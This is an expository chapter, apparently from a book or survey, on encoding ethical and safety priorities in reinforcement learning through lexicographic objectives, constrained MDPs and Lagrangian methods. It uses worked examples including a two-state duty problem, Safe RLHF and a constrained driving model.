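Safety First violates continuity. Let A be a delivery worth 10, B a delivery worth 9, and C the death of a pedestrian. Continuity requires some probability of C at which trying for A is exactly as good as getting B for certain. If a death counted as −1,000,000, that probability would be about one in a million. Under Safety First, trying for A is better than B when the risk of C is zero and worse at any positive risk, so there is no break-even point.

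Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone who gives up continuity but keeps the other three axioms still maximises an expected utility, but that utility is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. His theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that two numbers are enough if there is one unsafe outcome and continuity still holds among the safe ones. A safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets the pair (0, u), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0).

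The utility of a gamble is the average of these pairs, weighted by probability. One gamble in the paper has a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of y. If x is worth 8 and y is worth 4, its utility is (−0.33, 4.67), where the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. Any gamble with a smaller chance of the unsafe outcome is better, even if its second number is zero.

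### A safer route and a richer one

In the paper's example, an agent makes four moves on a small graph. Every move out of certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster, and other states give rewards. From a green state, the optimal policy goes left, which is safer, and forgoes the high rewards on the right. From a red state, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right for the rewards.

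Suppose, for example, that every route gives a reward only at the end, 2 on the left and 10 on the right. From green, the left route has one risky move and the right route has two. From red, each route has one risky move.

| Start | Direction | Chance of staying safe | Two-part utility | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | left | 0.9 | (−0.1, 1.8) | yes |
| Green | right | 0.81 | (−0.19, 8.1) | no |
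| Red | left | 0.9 | (−0.1, 1.8) | no |
| Red | right | 0.9 | (−0.1, 9) | yes |

A disaster penalty above 6.3/0.09 = 70 would give the same choices here. If the reward on the right rose from 10 to 100, the penalty would have to exceed 880, but the two-part utility would need no adjustment.

The second number differs slightly from an ordinary return because every history that ends in disaster gets the same pair, (−1, 0), whatever the agent earned beforehand. A reward of 5 collected just before a move with a 0.1 chance of disaster therefore adds only 4.5.

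### Optimal policies keep their usual form

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a lexicographic MDP has a vector of rewards, and the designer compares policies by their expected returns in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a finite lexicographic MDP still has a stationary, deterministic, uniformly optimal policy.

The proof removes actions in stages. By the theorem for ordinary MDPs, the policies that are best for the first objective are exactly those that choose, in every state, among the actions with the highest first Q-value. Deleting all other actions leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy is equally good on the first objective. The same theorem then applies to the second objective in the smaller MDP, and so on down the list. (Constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity, and they can lose uniform optimality.)

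The theorem assumes that the discount multiplier on each objective is always below 1, but the two-part safety utility has a multiplier of exactly 1 on safety. Discounting safety would satisfy the assumption but distort the priority. With γ = 0.9, a 20% chance of a death ten steps from now would count as about 7%, less than a 10% chance of a death now.

The conclusion holds even if safety is not discounted. If the agent always chooses an action that leaves the lowest achievable chance of disaster unchanged, its actual chance of disaster cannot exceed that minimum, however long the episode lasts. The first stage of the proof therefore still works, and the second needs only an ordinary discount on the task reward.

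### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a designer can replace several rewards with one. They assumed that the designer ranks all policies, including randomised ones, by their expected returns on the separate rewards. They proved that a single reward on states and actions can reproduce this ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

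The proof uses occupancies, the discounted counts of visits to each state-action pair. Any reward's expected return is a linear function of these counts, so if the new return depends only on the old returns, it must be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under similar conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

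A corollary is that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking if at least two of the ranked rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A reward is trivial if all policies get the same return from it, and two rewards are opposite if one ranks all policies in the reverse order of the other. The robot on the pavement is an exception because its more ethical policies always get a lower task return. Policies that tie on ethics also tie on the task, so the ethical reward alone gives the full lexicographic ranking.

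Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* why the difficulty depends on continuous values. If two costs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, multiplying the first by 10 and adding the second gives the lexicographic order. The pair (3, 7) becomes 37, and the second digit affects a comparison between two such numbers only when their first digits are equal.

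They proved that no function, linear or otherwise, can do this if the costs can be any non-negative real numbers. The standard argument is that each value of the first cost would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the values of the second. These stretches could not overlap, so each would have to contain a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so there are not enough fractions for all the stretches.

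### The right optimum with the wrong ranking

These results are consistent with the theorem that a finite ethical weight is enough, because that theorem concerns only which policies rank first. One example is an MDP with three deterministic policies, listed with a randomised policy that follows the first 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. Each policy's score is its individual return plus the weight times its ethical return.

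| Policy | Ethical return | Individual return | Lexicographic rank | Score, weight 100 | Score, weight 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and good at the job | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean but poor at the job | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly harmful | −0.001 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | −6 |
| Mixture | −0.0001 | 4.9 | 3 | 4.89 | 3.9 |

Both weights rank the right policy first, but with a weight of 100, the slightly harmful policy beats the harmless but low-reward one by 2.9. Any weight above 3,000 corrects this, because the reward advantage of 3 divided by the harm difference of 0.001 is 3,000. In general, a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight ranks all of them correctly from a given starting state.

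The corollary holds because policies can be randomised. With a weight of 10,000, the mixture still beats the clean but poor policy. A weight above 39,000 would reverse that, but a mixture with a small enough share of the harmful policy would still beat the clean one. The same is true for every finite weight.

Skalse and Abate point out that training in complex environments, such as robotics, usually stops short of the best policy. The reward therefore has to rank mediocre policies correctly too. At a weight of 100, a designer choosing between the second and third policies in the table by their scores would pick the harmful one. If training always found the optimum, the reward would only need to make the desired policy the unique optimum. This is possible for any stationary deterministic policy, for instance with a reward that is 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others.

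A large weight does limit the damage. If no policy earns more than 5 from the job, any policy that scores at least 1 with a weight of 100 has an ethical shortfall of at most 4/100 = 0.04. With a weight of 10,000, the limit is 0.0004. This bound may be good enough for a designer who cares about the amount of harm, but it does not give strict priority to avoiding harm.

No single weight works in every environment, because the weight needed grows without limit as the expected harm shrinks. A weight of a million fails if the agent can gain 2 from an expected harm of one millionth, since the penalty is only 1. A lexicographic order needs no weight, so the designer can choose it before knowing the environment. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler single reward may be enough for a task in a known, fixed environment.

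### Learning with strict priorities

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning to a ranked list of rewards. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each reward. To choose an action, it first keeps the actions whose value on the top reward is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the second reward, and so on down the list, then picks at random from those that remain. It also occasionally tries a random action. Each table uses the ordinary Q-learning update, except that the maximum is taken only over actions that passed the filters for all higher-ranked rewards.

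The tolerance is needed because estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose the sales robot has three possible answers, and its ethical reward comes from customer complaints, which are noisy.

| Answer | True ethical value | Estimated ethical value | Individual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | −1 | −0.98 | 1 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| Tell the truth and offer a warranty | 0 | −0.004 | 0.8 |

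The third answer is the right one because it is as honest as the second and sells better. With τ = 0, the robot picks the second answer because of a difference of 0.007 that is just noise, without considering sales. With τ = 0.05, it keeps both honest answers and picks the third. With τ = 1, all three answers pass both filters and the robot picks one at random, so it lies a third of the time. A 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári is the special case with τ = 0.

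Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
4. The step sizes meet the usual Q-learning condition.
5. The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in the same state, on any reward.

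Only the fifth condition is new. Taken literally, it excludes exact ties, the only cases where a lower reward matters, so it makes sense only for the smallest nonzero difference. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong because a designer generally cannot know that difference in advance.

Shrinking the tolerance during training does not fully solve this. If it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may permanently treat one of two tied actions as worse. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work but have not proved it.

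If the designer guesses τ, the agent eventually loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the top reward, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that bound is 0.5. The loss can reach this bound if an action does 0.05 of harm at every step and earns slightly more than a harmless one. The agent then treats the two as ethically tied and does the harm forever.

The same limit holds for the second reward, but there is none for the third. A small example with costs, where lower is better, shows why. Let the tolerance be 0.1 and suppose there are two plans:

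- Plan A costs 0, 5 and 1 on the three objectives.
- Plan B costs 0.05, 2 and 100.

Plan A is the lexicographic optimum. Both plans pass the first filter, but B is so much better on the second cost that the next filter removes A. The agent is left with B, whose third cost is 100 here but could be as large as we like. Razzaq and colleagues found the same problem in motion planning. Their planner for ranked costs has a guarantee for two objectives, and for more than two they suggest approximating the full set of undominated plans.

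Other researchers have had the same difficulty with tolerances. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues in which the designer states how far each objective may fall below its best value, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows. Wray and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges for suitable allowances, but these are generally too tight to express what a user wants. Fixed thresholds below the maximum, such as arriving within 30 minutes, cause a more serious problem because the Bellman equation no longer holds. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier continuous-action methods for requiring the designer to tune thresholds to the scale of the rewards. Its own method instead adjusts the policy directly, altering each update so that it does not conflict with higher-ranked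 objectives.

Skalse and colleagues also built versions with neural networks and compared them with three algorithms for constrained problems, using ten runs in each environment. In a large grid with unsafe squares, their value-based version was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-based versions were about as safe as most of the comparison algorithms and earned the most reward.

The third environment was a busy road junction, where the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm learned to collect more reward but still collided about as often as an agent acting at random. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that cannot improve on the first objective still improves on the second. Ethically, the result is alarming because avoiding collisions had strict priority over reaching the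 destination. As with ordinary Q-learning, the convergence theorem does not cover neural networks or behaviour during training.

### The case for one number

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a goal fits the hypothesis if and only if it satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth about time. Under the fifth axiom, placing the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that event.

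Bowling and colleagues neither endorse nor reject the hypothesis outright. They grant that vectors of rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but point out that these goals violate at least one axiom. A strict ethical priority violates continuity, so anyone defending such a priority has to argue that continuity is unreasonable when lives are at stake.

Everyday choices suggest that it is reasonable to accept a slightly higher risk of harm for a large enough benefit. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university, which has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose one route takes ten minutes and has a crash risk of 1 in a million, while another takes ten hours and has a risk of 0.999 in a million. A taxi that gives strict priority to avoiding crashes takes the ten-hour route to reduce the risk by one in a billion. If staying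 parked is safer than any route, it stays parked. Punctuality and energy use affect its choice only between options with exactly equal risk, which may not exist on real roads.

If the reward is a single number, the designer has to say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a crash. If the answer is ten million, lowering the chance of a crash by one in a billion justifies at most 0.01 minutes of delay, so the taxi takes the short route. Any taxi that drives at all has some such exchange rate implicit in its behaviour, though many people would find it distasteful to write down.

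Shakerinava and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where one objective cannot be traded for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest that these objectives might be used to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. Strict priority is easier to defend there if the system can avoid the forbidden outcome and still do its work. Many policies then tie at zero risk, and the second objective ranks them.

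A tolerance would also restore the taxi's short route by letting the agent ignore differences in risk below one in a million. But the agent would ignore them on every trip, and over a million trips the neglected risk could add up to one extra crash. The designer also has to choose the tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses agents that first minimise norm violations and then maximise reward, and it prefers the strict version because the choice of a threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. For the taxi, this choice is hard to avoid, and it is again a judgement about how much risk a faster journey is worth.

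## Duties that must be met on average and the failure of fixed penalties

Instead of ranking harm above everything else or choosing a price for it, a designer can set a limit. A hospital might require a delivery robot to give way to patients in at least 95% of encounters, and then ask for the fastest deliveries that respect this rule. A constrained MDP, in which some expected returns must reach set thresholds, has this form. With a single duty, the problem is to

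maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≥ c

where J is the expected individual return of policy π, D is its expected return on a "duty reward", and c is the threshold. Both returns are averages over chance and over the places where the agent may start, so a bad episode can be offset by a good one. (A limit that must hold inside each episode is a different requirement.)

### The problem as a linear programme

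Because expected returns are linear in the occupancies (the discounted visit counts), a constrained MDP is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, restate it in this form. Let x(s, a) be the unknown occupancies, r the individual reward, d the duty reward and μ(s) the probability of starting in state s. The programme maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) under these conditions:

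- Σ x(s, a) d(s, a) ≥ c
- Σ over a of x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′
- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The middle equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Once a solver has found the occupancies, the policy chooses each action in a state with probability proportional to that action's occupancy there. If any policy meets the threshold, some stationary policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise.

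*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example with two states, Left and Right, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first reward counts. In Left, the agent can stay, which gives a task reward and a duty reward of 0 each, or move to Right, which gives a task reward of 1 and a duty reward of −1. In Right, it can only stay, which gives 1 for both. The agent could be a robot that helps somebody by doing its job in Right, but has to let somebody down to get there from Left.

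Suppose the robot starts in Left with probability 0.75, and the duty return must be at least 0. The occupancy of Right is then 0.25, and the two occupancies in Left add up to 0.75. If m is the occupancy of moving, the task return is m + 0.25 and the duty return is 0.25 − m. The largest m that meets the threshold is 0.25, which leaves 0.5 for staying. The optimal policy therefore stays with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and its task return is 0.5. The best deterministic policy that meets the threshold always stays, and its task return is 0.25, half the optimum.

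Without the duty, some corner of the programme's feasible region is optimal, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The duty can exclude the best corner, in which case the new optimum lies partway along an edge between two deterministic policies and requires some randomness. With n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

### Why no penalty weight works

A designer might try to replace the threshold with a penalty by adding w times the duty reward to the task reward. Moving from Left then gives a reward of 1 − w, and staying gives 0.

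| Weight w | Optimal behaviour in Left | Task return | Duty return |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | always move | 1 | −0.5 |
| above 1 | always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| exactly 1 | anything | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| (constrained optimum) | stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a weight below 1, the optimal policy violates the duty, and with a weight above 1, it gives up more of the task than the duty requires. At exactly 1, every policy has a combined return of 0.5, so the reward doesn't distinguish the right policy from the others. Q-learning would still converge to the correct values, but they would be tied.

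This is consistent with the theorem that a large enough ethical weight exists in the Public Civility Game. The theorem requires the best attainable ethical return, which is 0.25 here, and any weight above 1 achieves it. The fixed penalty fails when the threshold lies strictly between the values that two deterministic policies achieve.

The discount factor of 0 keeps the arithmetic short but does not cause the failure. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reworks the example with γ = ¼ and a 7/9 chance of starting in Left. The only optimal stationary policy then chooses each of the two actions in Left with probability ½, and the weight at which all policies tie is 2.

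### The right policy depends on where the agent starts

If the robot starts in Left with probability b, and b is at least ½, it should stay there with probability (2b − 1)/b.

| Chance of starting in Left | Optimal probability of staying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 1 |

No stationary policy is optimal for all these starting distributions, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one that is. The results in the table are also ethically uncomfortable. When more episodes start in Right, where the duty is easy, the robot can let down a larger share of the people it meets in Left, even though nothing about those people has changed.

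Always staying is still optimal from each state taken separately, because a robot that is sure to start in Left has no good deeds elsewhere to offset a move. That changes if we add a state where the robot does a good deed worth 0.45 on the duty and then goes to Left. If γ is 0.9 and the episode ends after the choice in Left, a robot that starts with the good deed may move with probability q as long as 0.45 − 0.9q ≥ 0, so its best choice is q = ½. A robot that starts in Left must always stay. A policy that looks only at the current state has to move with the same probability in Left wherever the robot started, so it cannot be optimal from both starts.

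### A patrol that no weighting produces

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two duties and no discounting. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

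Suppose each step at the base gives a reward of 1 and each step in a region gives a reward equal to that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. The regions share the other half, so they cannot both get a third of its time. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both weights are 1, every step gives the same reward, so all policies are equally good.

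Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that this task is not contrived. Duties to divide time or attention are common, and a care robot with two wards to check on would face the same problem.

### Why the absence of a duality gap does not help

Optimisation theory seems at first to promise a way out. For a weight λ, let g(λ) be the highest value that any policy can reach on

J(π) + λ (D(π) − c)

This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier. For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as high as the constrained optimum, because a policy that meets the duty makes the second term zero or positive. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest g(λ). In many difficult problems, this lowest value is above the constrained optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. In constrained MDPs, the gap is zero if some policy exceeds the threshold.

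In the two-state example, g(λ) is 1 − λ/2 up to λ = 1 and ¼ + λ/4 after that. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is ½, which equals the task return of the constrained optimum. Solving the dual problem therefore gives the right value and the right exchange rate, but every policy attains that value at λ = 1, including the one that always breaks the duty.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. If only one policy maximises it, that policy solves the constrained problem. But maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum. So when the constrained problem requires randomness, its solution must tie with a deterministic policy that doesn't solve it. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the best multiplier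 turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy. It is still a bad strategy, because the opponent could switch to paper. Similarly, always moving is a best response to a multiplier of 1, but it creates an incentive to raise the multiplier.

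### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Most algorithms for constrained problems let it rise. They alternate between improving the policy for the current multiplier and correcting the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (c − D) )

The penalty rises when the measured duty return D is below the threshold c and falls when D is above it. The step size η controls how fast the penalty changes. The table follows the two-state example with η = 0.6, assuming the agent finds the best policy for each multiplier.

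| Round | Multiplier | Behaviour in Left | Task return | Duty return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | move | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | move | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | move | 1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.05 | stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.9 | move | 1 | −0.5 |

Rounds 4 to 6 then repeat forever. Averaged over each cycle, the robot stays two thirds of the time, earns 0.5 on the task and scores 0 on the duty, which is the constrained optimum. But no single round uses the optimal policy. If training stops after round 7, the designer deploys a robot that fails in its duty to everybody it meets in Left.

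Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general version for long-run averages. Suppose some policy exceeds every threshold, and no duty reward differs from its threshold by more than B. If the agent keeps updating the multipliers while it acts, its behaviour meets the duties with probability one, and its average task reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. That margin is 0.3 in the table's setting, although the cycle happens to reach the optimum. The theorem covers the agent's behaviour over time and does not guarantee that any single policy is close to optimal.

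The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. In a simulation by Szepesvári, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when it was updated faster than the multiplier. When the multiplier was updated faster, the policy settled, although slowly. He notes that nearly all papers on learning in constrained MDPs nevertheless update the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

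Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, are among them. Under assumptions about the shape of the problem, they prove that their method reaches a policy that meets the constraint, but they do not prove that this policy is optimal. They compared it with fixed penalties on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The table below covers three of the robots, and each cell gives the torque followed by the reward.

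| Penalty | Half-cheetah | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8%, 2,990 | 28.6%, 617 | 24.6%, 3,364 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.4%, 3,199 |
| 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 13.6%, 824 |
| 100 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 30.5%, 119 | 17.8%, 266 |
| Adjusted during training | 26.7%, 1,547 | 24.3%, 606 | 25.2%, 592 |

For the half-cheetah, each fixed penalty either left the torque far too high or stopped the robot from doing anything useful. The adjusted penalty gave a compromise, though slightly over the limit. It did badly on the walker, which earned more than five times as much with no penalty and still met the limit.

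### Getting a usable policy at the end

The simplest remedy is to keep every policy from training and draw one at random for each deployment. This mixture has the right averages, but Lu and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous because the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. In the two-state example, one robot in three would let down everybody in Left. Storing thousands of neural networks is also impractical, and averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

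Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and multiplier, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After deployment, the multiplier keeps changing according to the update rule and records how far the agent has fallen behind on each duty. For example, if the agent must visit several regions and one has gone unvisited for too long, that region's multiplier rises and the agent goes there. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The drawback is that somebody has to keep measuring the duty for as long as the agent operates.

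Other researchers change the updates so that the final policy is itself nearly optimal, a property called last-iterate convergence. Ordinary updates circle the solution because the policy and the multiplier are each updated using the other's previous value. In the standard example, one player chooses x to minimise xy and another chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but with a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update multiplies the players' distance from the solution by √1.01, so they spiral outwards.

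Optimistic updates replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path inwards. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, prove that this leads to the constrained optimum when the algorithm works directly with occupancies. In general, both the policy and the multiplier must use optimistic updates. They also trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its body below a height limit. With ordinary updates, the agent alternated during training between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. With optimistic updates, it learned to walk on its knees. An agent whose multiplier was fixed at its average from earlier training runs did worse, as the two-state example would suggest. Averaging the ordinary method's learning curve over several runs made it look stable by hiding the swings within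 each run.

Regularised updates add a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a quadratic term for the multiplier, so that the altered problem has a single solution. Ding and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for both regularised and optimistic updates. To get within ε of the optimum, the regularised method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a million times as many. The optimistic method needs only about log²(1/ε) updates, with a constant that depends on the problem. A designer can also ensure that the last policy meets the real threshold by training with a slightly higher one.

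Lu and colleagues use an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term in the duty return. In the two-state example, with a penalty parameter of 1, the agent maximises

J + λD − D²/2

At λ = 1, J + D is 0.5 for every policy, so the agent maximises 0.5 − D²/2. The only solution is D = 0, which means staying with probability 2/3. The quadratic term breaks the tie because it squares an expected return. No reward on states and actions can reproduce that, so the agent is no longer solving an ordinary MDP. Under their update rule, the multiplier starts at 0, climbs to 0.75 in three rounds and then halves its distance from 1 in every round. The probability of moving falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.5 and 0.42, approaching 1/3.

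### Tossing a coin over how to treat people

A designer who wants to avoid randomness could look for the best deterministic policy, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard.

Szepesvári's proof uses a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town, and the discount factor γ is ½. If a deterministic policy brings the agent home every k steps, its return is 1/(1 − ½ᵏ). Two constraints can force the return to equal 1/(1 − ½ᴺ), so the agent must come home after exactly N steps. A deterministic agent that revisited another town on the way would loop forever without getting home, so it has to visit every town once. Finding such a tour is a well-known hard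 problem. The linear programme avoids this difficulty if the policy may randomise.

Szepesvári accepts that randomising is often hard to defend. A company that randomises what each customer sees can make the results reproducible by controlling the random numbers, but it still has trouble explaining or answering for a particular decision. The objection is stronger for ethical conduct, because one person in Left gets help and the next does not, and the robot can give no reason for the difference.

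The threshold is partly to blame, however. The designer has already permitted the agent to let some people down as long as others are helped, and the coin toss only uses that permission. For a duty such as not lying, the permission is the problem. Raising the threshold to the best attainable value removes the permission and the need for a coin toss, and a large fixed penalty then works again. For duties to share out time or scarce help, an average is a sensible requirement, and a lottery at least gives everyone in the same position the same chance.

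An agent that remembers its past steps can often follow a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random. In the patrol problem, it could repeat a six-step cycle of one step at base, two in the first region, one at base and two in the second region. It would spend exactly a third of its time in each place, and every move would be explainable. Likewise, the robot in Left could move on every third occasion. A fixed schedule is easier to audit than random choice, but people who learn the pattern can exploit it.

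### Constraints on language and driving models

Developers have begun to train large models in this way. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a constrained MDP in which each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). It argues that safe and ethical language involves constraints, such as a ban on inciting harm, as well as a reward.

The best-known method is Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trains one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the language model then maximises average helpfulness, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, while average harm across all prompts must not exceed a limit. Harmless replies can have negative harm scores, so nine replies scoring −1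 and one scoring 9 would together meet a limit of 0. Follow-up methods replace the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of harm.

The penalty for drifting also creates an exception to the failure of fixed weights, because it leaves exactly one optimal policy for each multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with two possible replies. The helpful one scores 1 on helpfulness and −0.7 on safety, and the other scores 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the model may give the helpful reply at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. With their drift penalty of 0.05, their formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

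| Fixed safety weight | Probability of the helpful but unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.05 | 14% |
| 1.1 | 5% |

In this example, a fixed penalty weight of exactly 1 selects the right policy, but a weight 5% too low nearly doubles the rate of unsafe replies. Adjusting the weight during training can also fail. Ordinary updates did not converge, although optimistic ones did.

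Li and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts. The scoring models rated the optimistic version both more helpful and safer than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues had chosen large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment shows that optimism adds robustness but doesn't show that it would outperform a well-tuned version of the ordinary method. For neural networks, their theorem guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, and how near depends on the approximation errors.

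*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares learned multipliers with fixed weights on a driving model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on difficult real scenes. The overall score for a scene is zero if the model breaks a basic rule.

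| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights, hand-tuned | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress along its route but drove less safely than before training. Learned multipliers had the opposite effect, although the model still missed the 99% target for avoiding collisions and for staying within the drivable area. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so better ones may exist. On a second set of synthetic scenes, an older constrained method scored slightly higher than their method (0.536 against 0.516).

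Girgis and colleagues use a training algorithm that compares each output with a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If the reward and penalties are added together before this step, the division changes their relative influence, and a multiplier no longer has its intended effect. They therefore standardise each part separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. This makes training more stable, but they acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. As a result, theorems about that Lagrangian do not directly apply to the model they trained.

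They also trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and treating correctness as a constraint. A rival method without thresholds cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to an average of 127 tokens, and 76.8% were correct. With the constraint, answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct.

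## Space Traders and learning under a required success rate

An agent that must meet a duty on average often has to randomise, but a designer who must explain each decision may insist on a deterministic policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that such a policy can be hard to learn, even in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem, Space Traders, has only nine deterministic policies. No weighted sum of the rewards selects the best one, and a common extension of Q-learning settles on a policy that takes longer than the best one and succeeds no more often.

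### Two journeys and three routes

A trader takes a shipment from its home planet to another planet and brings back the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each journey. The indirect route is slow but always works. Pirates sometimes stop ships on the direct route. A teleporter takes no time but fails most often. A failure on either journey ends the episode. The trader gets a success reward of 1 for returning home with the payment, and a time reward equal to minus the time each journey takes.

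| Journey | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
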